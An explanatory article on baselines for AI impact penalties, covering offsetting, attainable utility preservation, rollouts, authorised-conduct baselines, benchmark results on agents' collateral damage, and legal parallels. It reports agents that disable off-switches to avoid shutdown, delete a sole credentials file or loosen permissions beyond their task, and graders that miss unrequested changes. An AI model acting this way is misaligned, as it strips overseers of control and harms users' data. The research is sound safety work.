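The baseline removed the interference without making the agent less careful elsewhere. This time, Krakovna and colleagues chose β without a hidden score, by taking the highest value that still let the agent finish its task. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, so they tried a small neural network that estimates the values. With the network, the baseline cut interference in Sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, but the agent still caused 0.22 side effects per episode in Box and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle. The approximation seems to filter out other people's effects better than it prevents the agent's own.

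They leave the choice of baseline policy to future work. The baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or sensible, but many environments have no obvious no-op. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that doing nothing is still the usual choice in research on side effects. It also describes a related proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. In the office with the invoices, that comparison would be closer to what the staff would have done by themselves.

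### Putting the vase back

The main fault of the initial inaction baseline is that it encourages offsetting. In the gridworld version of the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent earns a one-time reward of 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline because the vase breaks there.

Suppose the penalty is half a point per step and 18 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent leaves the vase in safety, it ends with 50 − 9 = 41 points. If it puts the vase back immediately, and the vase breaks two steps later, it ends with about 49. A smaller β narrows the gap but never reverses it.

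Krakovna and colleagues found offsetting with most deviation measures. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, while the measures that led to offsetting mostly reduced the score to 0.

| Deviation measure | γ below 1 | γ exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
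| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes leaves it safe | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Puts the vase back | Not tested |

The two clear successes occur because γ is exactly 1, so the number of steps doesn't matter. An agent that has lifted the vase off can still put it back, so it has lost access to nothing and has no penalty to escape. But these measures also ignore every other change the agent could reverse, however much work that would take. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the partial success of attainable utility to a learning process that had probably not converged.

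The future-tasks method probably has the same fault, because in deterministic worlds it produces the same incentives as relative reachability with losses only, and it uses a γ below 1. None of its four test environments checks for offsetting.

Offsetting may do more harm the longer the agent runs. Naiff and Goel point out that people make decisions based on what an agent has changed, so reversing an old change can hurt those who have come to rely on it. An agent that moved a company's files to a new server last year would still have a reason to move them back. Naiff and Goel suggest restarting the comparison at intervals. The agent would plan a fixed number of steps at a time and compare the result with doing nothing over only those steps. It would then reverse its side effects within each stretch without trying to undo last year's work, but it would not be penalized for damage that appeared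 after the stretch ended.

### Paying for as long as the job stays done

Krakovna's answer to offsetting is to change the task reward and keep the baseline. The designer replaces the 50 points for lifting the vase with a smaller reward at every step in which the vase is whole, so the agent stops receiving reward if the vase breaks. If the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, and if it is smaller, the agent has no reason to rescue the vase in the first place. Any mess the agent makes on the way brings no reward and is penalized for as long as it lasts, so the agent still gains by clearing it up. This matters for tasks such as going to the shop, where the agent has to open the front door but should close it again.

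The reply works well for tasks whose results ought to last, but is less convincing for a task like making an omelette. An agent that earns a point for every moment the omelette exists has a reason to stop anyone from eating it, so the task reward brings back the incentive to interfere. The designer could instead reward the agent for the diner having eaten, which stays true afterwards, but would first have to notice the problem.

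If the agent is rewarded only when it succeeds, Krakovna suggests restarting the baseline each time it earns a reward. After rescuing the vase, the agent would be compared with a world in which it rescued the vase and then did nothing, where the vase is safe. The designer would still need to predict the later consequences of the agent's actions at each restart. Otherwise, the agent could avoid a penalty for delayed side effects by finishing a stage of its task.

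An incentive to clean up is useful only if the agent can do it, and recent agents are poor at this. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors language-model agents had made during ordinary tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from just after each error. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Some of the errors had no possible fix, but even on those with a known fix, the best model with a plan fully recovered only 54% of the time. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the error in place, including some duplicate payments. The initial inaction baseline would keep penalising such a payment after the task was done.

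Robots have similar trouble. In *LEAF* (2026), agents that accidentally undid a finished step restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of those attempts, and they rarely rechecked a subgoal after marking it complete. Nobody reports training any of these agents with an impact penalty, so a lack of incentive may explain part of the failure. The repair plans suggest that other causes contribute, since most models failed even when they knew what was wrong and how to fix it.

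No incentive can get an agent to repair permanent damage. In all nine cases where Dokme and colleagues could identify exactly when repair became impossible, it happened with the mistaken action itself. For such errors, a penalty that lasts for the rest of the run can only discourage the action beforehand, and only if the agent foresees the result.

### The no-action alternative

The legal counterpart of this baseline is the no-action alternative under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Unlike a baseline of existing conditions, it includes whatever growth or decline would happen without the project.

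When agencies reviewed a planned toll bridge to the Outer Banks of North Carolina, they forecast that by 2035 the area would have about 10,800 homes and hotel rooms without the bridge and 13,200 with it, so they attributed 2,400 to the bridge. If they had used existing conditions as the baseline, they would have attributed all the building since the review began to the bridge, including building expected without it.

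Opponents argued that the agencies had included the bridge in the baseline, because the forecasts drew on local plans that assumed someone would build it. In 2023 a federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Diaz explained in *No Mid-Currituck Bridge-Concerned Citizens and Visitors Opposed to the Mid-Currituck Bridge* that the agencies had worked backwards from those plans to estimate development without the bridge. In 2012 the same court had ruled against the state's transport department over a toll road, where the "no-build" figures did assume the road.

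An AI agent can end up in its own baseline in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal to switch the AI on failed to arrive, the designers would probably try again. The baseline world would then soon contain the AI too, and comparing the two worlds would hide most of its effects. A designer who predicts the future of a shared folder from logs made while the agent was running risks the same mistake.

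"No action" can also mean two things. In the Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), it means not going ahead with a new project, or continuing the present management when the proposal is to update an existing programme. The council has since withdrawn this guidance. In February 2025 it also published an interim rule removing its NEPA regulations, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made that rule final without changes. The statute still refers to a no-action alternative.

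The distinction is still useful for agents that replace older software. Suppose an agent takes over from a program that backed up the folder every night. The agent can skip the backups without penalty if the baseline has no backup program, but it incurs a penalty for each missing backup if the old program is still running in the baseline.

The legal parallel fails because the timing differs. An agency makes its comparison before it approves the bridge, and nothing in NEPA would reward it for building the bridge and then demolishing it to match the forecast for a world without one. An impact penalty repeats the comparison at every step, including those after the agent has collected its reward.

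## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing:

s′ₜ = T_∅(sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the state actually reached one step ago, including all the agent's earlier effects, and T_∅ is again one step of doing nothing.

The advantage of this baseline is that it penalizes the agent once for each effect, when the agent causes it, and never for doing nothing. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent loses half a point once, for lifting the vase off the belt, and keeps 49.5 of its 50 points. After that, the vase stays off the belt even if the agent does nothing, so putting it back would avoid no penalty and could only add one. The agent also has no reason to take the sushi, because it isn't penalized for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tried this baseline with all their deviation measures and found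 neither interference nor offsetting.

The baseline also includes other people's reactions to the agent's earlier actions. If an agent moved a company's files to a new server last year and the staff have adapted, the baseline now includes the new arrangement, so moving the files back would count as a new effect.

Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), adds in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline makes standard reinforcement learning methods easier to apply, because a program can compute it from the previous state alone. The initial inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start.

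### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline as part of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses their attainable-utility measure to compare each action with a no-op. They call the goals in that measure auxiliary rewards. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at i. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is:

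PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

If a is the no-op, every term is zero. The size of the sum is otherwise arbitrary, since multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total the agent could collect after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the ordinary task reward, and λ does the same job as β.

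The division makes λ easier to interpret. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can collect nothing under any auxiliary reward. Before division, the penalty for that last move therefore equals the scale, so the goal is worth 1 − λ after the penalty. At their default λ of 0.67, the goal is worth 0.33, and if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is generally safe, because a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

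### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP by changing one part at a time, in what researchers call an ablation study. They used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, as in Box.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing up and down.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
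- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 point for finishing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 if it caused the side effect, so finishing with the side effect scored −1. In Correction, the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best it could do was accept shutdown and score 0. Each trial used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, except for the agent with no penalty and the version of AUP without forecasts.

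| Agent | Tests failed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | None | |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Offset | The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it whole costs points at every step |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference | The comparison understates the effect of disabling the switch, and the pallet's own movement counts as a change |
| AUP, losses only | Correction | Avoiding shutdown lowers none of the auxiliary values |
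| AUP without forecasts | Correction | A one-step comparison understates the effect of disabling the switch |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction baseline, losses only | Correction, Offset | It combines the faults of that baseline and of counting only losses |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction | The agent goes straight for the goal |

The top three rows differ only in the baseline, so they are good evidence that the stepwise baseline caused the improvement. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. But Offset only checks whether an agent wrongly undoes its own work. None of the five worlds contains a mess that the agent ought to clear up, so an agent that never undoes anything can still pass every test.

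### Effects that arrive later

The plain stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still whole and in mid-air. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at the latest step would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes a broken vase.

Turner and colleagues calculate how much a one-step comparison can understate an action's effect in a version of Correction where the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent is switched on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent is really choosing between staying on and being switched off, which differ in value by 250.

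The remedy is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the agent's action with one from the baseline state. The vase hits the ground in the first rollout and is still in the agent's hands in the second. In the off-switch example, the agent stays on in one rollout and shuts down in the other, so the penalty is now large.

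Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving less weight to distant ones. For a goal g, the value of a state s becomes:

RV(s; g) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(T_∅ᵏ(s); g)

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and V is the value of each predicted state under g. A permanent loss that begins k steps ahead has a weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks two steps from now counts for 98% of its full value, and one that breaks a hundred steps from now counts for about 37%.

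Rollouts introduce their own error because they model the agent as doing nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare for its landing, so the predicted damage may be far worse than anything the robot would really cause. They suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next. The penalty for a risky first move would then depend on whether the agent later makes it safe, but the penalty would also change whenever training changed the agent's behaviour.

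### The door and the red light

Rollouts also give the agent no reason to undo what it has started. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues showed this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. The wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty p. At the next step it can walk on or close the door. Doing nothing would now lead to a broken vase, so walking on adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't cancel p. It also takes an extra step, and if the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent receives another penalty of about p for departing from the baseline.

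In Krakovna's other example, which is worse, a car has to drive from A to B along a straight road and is rewarded for reaching B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default, and on the way a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens. At the light, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the collision adds no further penalty, while braking takes time and probably adds another penalty.

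Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help. If reaching B is worth more than the penalty for accelerating, the agent drives and runs the light. If it is worth less, the agent never sets off. Stopping at the light and then driving on always scores lower than running it. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake, because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive.

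Stuart Armstrong, who had helped write the early proposal about a signal on a wire, argued instead that the agent needs to know that killing a pedestrian is bad while startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the agent should have a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small, and that the deviation measure determines how strong that reason is. Krakovna seems right about this example, because even with a perfect scale of harms, the baseline would already include the collision by the time the car reached the light.

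### The shared folder again

In the shared folder, the agent changes a setting at hour 1 that will delete 5 files at hour 3. Without a forecast, the agent is never penalized for this, because no file is missing at hour 1, and by hour 3 the deletion happens whether or not the agent acts at that moment. With rollouts to hour 3, the agent receives a 5-point penalty as soon as it changes the setting, because the forecast falls from 90 files to 85. The table shows the total penalty for the whole run.

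| What the agent does after hour 1 | Files at hour 3 | No forecast, lost files | Rollouts, lost files | Rollouts, lost and extra files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reverses its own setting | 90 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Cancels the scheduled job | 95 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Does both | 100 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

If only lost files count, the agent's penalty is 5 in every row, so it has no reason to interfere and none to repair its mistake. If extra files count too, reversing the setting adds 5 to the penalty, because it saves files that would by then be lost if the agent did nothing. The agent is therefore penalized more for the outcome the owners want than for leaving the damage alone. The initial inaction baseline did better here, because it gave the agent a reason to reverse the setting.

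The 5-point penalty at hour 1 still gives the agent a reason to leave the setting alone if it can do its task without touching it. So the stepwise baseline can prevent avoidable damage, but it fails when the task requires a risky step that the agent should later make safe. It also leaves out past damage, because each loss becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison.

### Restarting the comparison after each reward

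Because of the door example, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this reward. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

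Krakovna's alternative, restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, is a hybrid of the two inaction baselines. If the last reward came at step k, the baseline is:

s′ₜ = T_∅ᵗ⁻ᵏ(sₖ)

Setting k to 0 gives the initial inaction baseline, and setting it to t − 1 gives the stepwise inaction baseline. On the way to the shop, the agent has earned no reward yet, so the baseline is still a house with its door closed and its vase intact. This gives the agent a reason to shut the door.

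The hybrid works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, but designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up training. If the car earned a point for every metre, the baseline would restart at nearly every step, and the agent would again have no reason to stop at the red light. In the folder example, suppose the agent receives its task reward at hour 2. A forecast made then gives the agent a reason to reverse its setting before hour 2 but not after, even though anyone could still save the files until hour 3.

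Lindner and colleagues suggest a different way to distinguish wanted from unwanted offsetting. Using a causal diagram, the designer could protect the effects of reaching the goal and let the agent undo everything else. This would distinguish the rescued vase from the open door, but someone has to supply the diagram, and the method doesn't yet cover tasks without a clear goal state.

### Comparing with the present moment

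A commenter on Krakovna's post, adamShimi, suggested comparing both possible next states with the current one. At the red light, a dead pedestrian is a much bigger change from the present than a stationary car, so the agent would brake. Alexander Turner replied that he liked the idea and often came back to it, but said it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown.

In the current state, the agent is on and can pursue all its auxiliary goals. After shutdown it can pursue none of them, so shutdown is an enormous change by the attainable-utility measure. With the single auxiliary reward for being on, the value drops from 250 to 0. The commenter expected the opposite, since letting oneself be switched off seems like the least intrusive thing to do. When the stepwise baseline uses rollouts, it doesn't penalize the agent for accepting shutdown if doing nothing would also lead to shutdown.

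### Paying to give up an option

Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent. According to *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, an agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Outside a few special cases, such as games against other players, time inconsistency usually suggests that something is wrong with the agent's goals.

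In Armstrong's example, a robot moves on a grid with a blue button, which gives a reward of r, and a red button, which gives p under the only auxiliary reward. Pressing the red button doesn't add to the robot's main reward, but the penalty depends on how quickly the robot could press it. Moving from n squares to m squares from the red button incurs a penalty of p·|γⁿ − γᵐ|. The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one, while a detour takes 46 steps and stays further away.

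Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 31 steps, which also delays any visit to the red button. It pays one penalty for losing that option. After that it can take the direct route without further penalty, because being closer no longer means it could press the red button sooner. With γ at 0.7, r at 2 and p at 1, Armstrong's formulas give these totals:

| Plan | Reward minus penalties |
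|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 |
| Direct route | −0.41 |
| Detour | −0.16 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct route | 0.03 |

The robot scores highest by giving up a move it was never going to make, but this depends on the numbers used. With γ at 0.99, the direct route scores 1.77 and blocking itself first scores 1.62, so the robot would walk straight to the button. Still, a designer can't easily rule out the bad cases in advance. Similar examples exist for the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so switching to either doesn't remove the problem.

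Armstrong soon traced the fault to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, so the agent can change the penalty by changing which actions are available. With a measure that depends only on the state of the world, such as a count of lost files, the agent gains nothing by restricting its own actions.

However, one can describe a blocked move as a fact about the world instead of a limit on the agent. The penalised reward is then an ordinary function of the world's state, and the agent is formally consistent, but it still puts itself in the state where the move has no effect. This behaviour matters more than how we label the blocked move, and it suggests that an agent might lower its penalty by changing what it appears able to do, for instance by passing its abilities to a second agent.

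### Recent uses

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction. The paper's gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The penalty is the average loss, relative to a no-op, across randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

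In a world with an empty vat on the shortest route, an agent given only the task reward left the vat intact in 3.8% of runs late in training. With the penalty, it did so in 99.5%. When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent without the penalty freed them in 98.7% of runs, but only because it was taking the shortest route. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.3%, and adding a separate reward for helping others raised it to 99.8%. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize leaving someone in the vat, because that is what happens if the agent does nothing. These worlds don't test for delayed effects, since the vat breaks immediately and the trapped person never moves.

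Newer methods keep the comparison but let the designer choose the default action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its penalty on the risk of harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can fix beforehand or take from a baseline policy. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) extend AUP to language-model agents, with a default such as doing nothing or deferring.

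The choice of default matters most where doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee counts as no damage, so the agent has no reason to avoid spilling it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but they note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

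## Comparing with what the agent was authorised or expected to do

On a winding road, a car crashes if the agent driving it does nothing, so a no-op baseline leaves any harm smaller than a crash unpenalised. If the deviation measure also penalises improvements over the baseline, it penalises the agent at every bend for not crashing. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent takes over a moving car from a human, the initial inaction baseline also contains a crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default, but this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they consider the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

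The authorised-conduct baseline takes its default from what people have permitted or normally expect. It replaces the no-op with a default policy, either from the start or for the latest action only:

s′ₜ = T_dᵗ(s₀) or s′ₜ = T_d(sₜ₋₁)

T_d moves the world forward one step, assuming the agent behaves as authorised. In the winding road example, the authorised behaviour is to follow the road and keep the coffee upright, so spilling the coffee now counts as a side effect.

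### What people expected

Rohin Shah, the lead researcher on inferring preferences from the state of a room, suggested in an online exchange with Victoria Krakovna that the natural baseline is what people expect to happen. In his traffic example, people expect others to drive normally, so they see normal driving as having almost no impact and a driver who passes out and causes an accident as having a large one. The stepwise baseline instead compares normal driving with what would happen if every other driver did nothing from this moment on. The road would fill with wrecks, so by this baseline normal driving has an enormous effect on you. The two baselines give the same result for stealing a wallet, because nobody expects to have a thief next to them.

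Krakovna thought the initial inaction baseline would handle traffic better, since it compares each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads are always empty in that baseline, and every other car counts as an impact because it stops you from driving at 120 miles an hour.

Krakovna also replied that expected conduct is a counterfactual too, since someone still has to model how the world would have unfolded if the agent had behaved as expected. People would have to supply a lot of information about their expectations, which may not be settled. For example, a person surprised by a friend's behaviour often feels at the same time that it was predictable. Shah largely agreed, and had offered the idea to explain what people mean by impact, without a clear way to turn it into code.

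Krakovna's objection is strongest when applied to how the world responds to the agent, which a designer also has to predict under any inaction baseline. The agent's own conduct is easier to specify, because a user who asks for a reply to one email has already said most of what the agent should do.

### Definitions of harm

Researchers who have tried to define harm mathematically have also ended up needing a default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action by comparing the actual outcome with what a default action would have led to. Leaving out the background conditions, their formula is:

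h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(U(y*) − U(y), 0)

Here a is the action, y is the actual outcome, and U measures how well off the affected person is. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. A cautious agent maximises U − λh, which has the same form as a reward with an impact penalty.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first does no harm, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have recovered untreated.

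Suppose someone withholds the first treatment. If the default is no treatment, the harm is zero, which seems right for a passing stranger with no duty of care. If the person is a doctor and clinical guidelines call for the treatment, then giving it is the default, and withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3, the difference between 80% and 50% survival. The two results differ only because the doctor has a duty to treat. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard the choice as part of the question, much as a drug trial has to specify what it compares the drug with.

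Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if that event, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome that leaves them below the default level rather than a better outcome. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips and the default therefore includes one, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

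Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because an authorised action can still do damage. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the actual and default actions are the same, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and choose no treatment as the default, because the question is about the drug and not the doctor's conduct. That answer works for a person who can pick a new default for each question, but less well for the designer of an agent, who has to fix the default beforehand. If the default is to follow instructions, the agent incurs no penalty for any damage the instructions cause.

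The comparison also depends on which alternatives are included. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its software is designed on the assumption that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so the car steers into a fence and injures the driver, Bob. The manufacturer says that the software's only other option was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have swerved. Whether the manufacturer can justify the injury as the lesser evil depends on whether the model includes the option of alerting Bob, which the manufacturer had left out.

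### Writing the permission down

Tests of language-model agents in 2026 often avoid predicting authorised conduct by listing the changes the agent is allowed to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as:

CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Collateral damage is every change the agent made except those the user explicitly authorised and a small allowance for implied bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after answering it. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models tested also added an unrequested comment to a linked support ticket.

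Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Of the 252 runs that met the goal but included an unauthorised change, 192 came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, for instance where two emails fit the description. In these tasks, the agent is supposed to ask before changing anything. There is no goal to check, so every run counts as having met it. On the other tasks, only 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. Successors to the best of these models have since come out, so current rates may well be lower.

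The list also depends on someone's judgement. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 of the changes without seeing the official verdicts. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and that majority matched the benchmark on 72. On the other 28, they couldn't agree on what the user had authorised, which is much the same problem Krakovna had raised about expectations. The rate of collateral damage falls to 7.6% under a looser policy that counts only changes visible to outsiders.

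An agent can also score well on collateral damage by checking with the user too often. Instructing three models to stop and ask before risky changes cut their collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but it lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which caused the least collateral damage in the main test, also asked most often when the request was already clear.

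Most users never write down what an agent may do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving coding agents the same tasks with and without a paragraph stating the limits. In these paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped the limits at a rate of 17.1% without the paragraph and never with it. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four agents tested deleted an old file holding the only copy of some login credentials. Written limits therefore work well, but a test that includes them mostly measures whether the agent can follow them.

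Qu and colleagues also count unauthorised reading of sensitive files, such as stored keys. Reading a file doesn't change it, so a penalty based on lost or altered files would miss this. A list of permitted actions can cover it.

### Graders that miss extra changes

A list of permitted changes is useful only if the agent's grading program checks it. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the grading programs of two well-known agent benchmarks by adding a change nobody had requested to correct solutions and running the official grader on the result.

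AppWorld simulates everyday phone apps. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to three colleagues who owe money for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received two, and the run still passed. The tests checked that each new request matched an expected one, but didn't count the requests. Across 48 tasks, he confirmed six runs that passed despite a duplicate change. With one added check on the number of new records for each affected type of task, the tests rejected all six runs and still passed the correct ones.

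In WorkArena, agents fill in forms in workplace software. Abrich filled in one extra field per run, and all 36 valid edited runs passed when the grader checked once after submission. A script in the web page raises a flag when an unrequested field changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Checking after every field caught the extra field whenever Abrich filled it first, but missed all eight runs in which he filled an extra text or reference field last. Storing the flag outside the page caught every case.

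Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the graders' code, so these counts don't show how often graders fail in general. The counts still matter because developers also use such graders to train agents. Abrich identified three training methods that would give the duplicate payment request full reward. These methods wouldn't encourage an agent to send duplicates, but they wouldn't correct an agent that already did so, perhaps by retrying after a slow response. Replacing the programs with AI judges wouldn't easily solve the problem, since AI judges often miss side effects.

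### The setting in the shared folder

Agents do make unrequested changes to settings, like the one in the shared folder. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analyses 437 harmless-looking requests that led an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something unsafe. In 41 of them, a vague wish such as "make it accessible" led the agent to loosen permissions or change who owned the files. The testers were looking for failures, so these counts don't show how often this happens in normal use.

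Suppose the agent in the folder example could have done its task without touching the setting. If it had acted as authorised, 90 files would remain at hour 3, because the owners' job would still have deleted the 10 drafts. The table compares two ways of applying this baseline. The first counts unauthorised changes, with or without an exception that lets the agent undo its own changes. The second counts files lost relative to authorised conduct from the start.

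| What the agent does after hour 1 | Files at hour 3 | Unauthorised changes | Unauthorised changes, undoing allowed | Lost files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Reverses its own setting | 90 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancels the scheduled job | 95 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Does both | 100 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Counting changes has a clear advantage at hour 1, because the agent is penalised as soon as it changes the setting and nobody has to forecast what will happen at hour 3. The agent also has a reason not to cancel the owners' job. But the penalty is 1 whether the setting deletes 5 files, 5,000 or none. Reversing the setting is a second unauthorised change, so a strict list discourages the repair that the owners want. An exception for undoing changes removes that obstacle, but the agent has a positive reason to make the repair only in the last column.

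If the owners had asked for the setting change without realising what it would do, neither method would penalise it. The change would be on the list, and the loss of 5 files would be part of the baseline.

### A refinery's unused permits

In the environmental case *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010), the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether a permission belongs in the baseline when its holder has never fully used it. The permits covered boilers at an oil refinery in Wilmington, a district of Los Angeles.

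New rules required diesel with far less sulphur by mid-2006. ConocoPhillips planned to make it at its refinery using new equipment as well as existing equipment, including four boilers and a power plant that supplied steam. The boilers and power plant would have to run much harder than before, but each would stay within the maximum heat output its permit already allowed.

The air quality district estimated that the project would add between 237 and 456 pounds a day of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and aggravate lung disease. Between 201 and 420 pounds of this would come from the extra steam. The district's threshold for a significant effect was 55 pounds. But its baseline included everything the permits allowed, so it didn't count the extra steam as an effect of the project. That left 36 pounds a day, and the district approved the project without a full environmental report. Local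 residents, labour unions and an environmental group sued.

The company and the district argued that the permits had given ConocoPhillips a vested right, which a baseline below the permitted maximum would take away. Under this doctrine, an owner who has spent substantial money in good faith reliance on a permit may go on using the property as the permit allows. Justice Werdegar answered that nobody was challenging the company's right to run its boilers, which could keep operating as before if the district refused the diesel project. The permits also gave no right to emit any particular amount of pollution. Even if a vested right prevented the district from imposing some remedy, the district would still have to work out the project's effects.

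Their second argument relied on time limits. California's environmental review law gives opponents 30 to 180 days to challenge an agency's decision, and the deadline for the boiler permits had long passed. Werdegar replied that the residents were challenging the diesel project's approval, and had done so in time.

The company and the district also cited earlier cases in which courts had accepted permitted levels as the baseline. Werdegar distinguished these because ConocoPhillips was adding a new process, while the earlier cases involved small modifications to projects that agencies had already reviewed, or existing facilities that were continuing to operate. One of those facilities was a medical waste plant renewing its permit with no change in operations.

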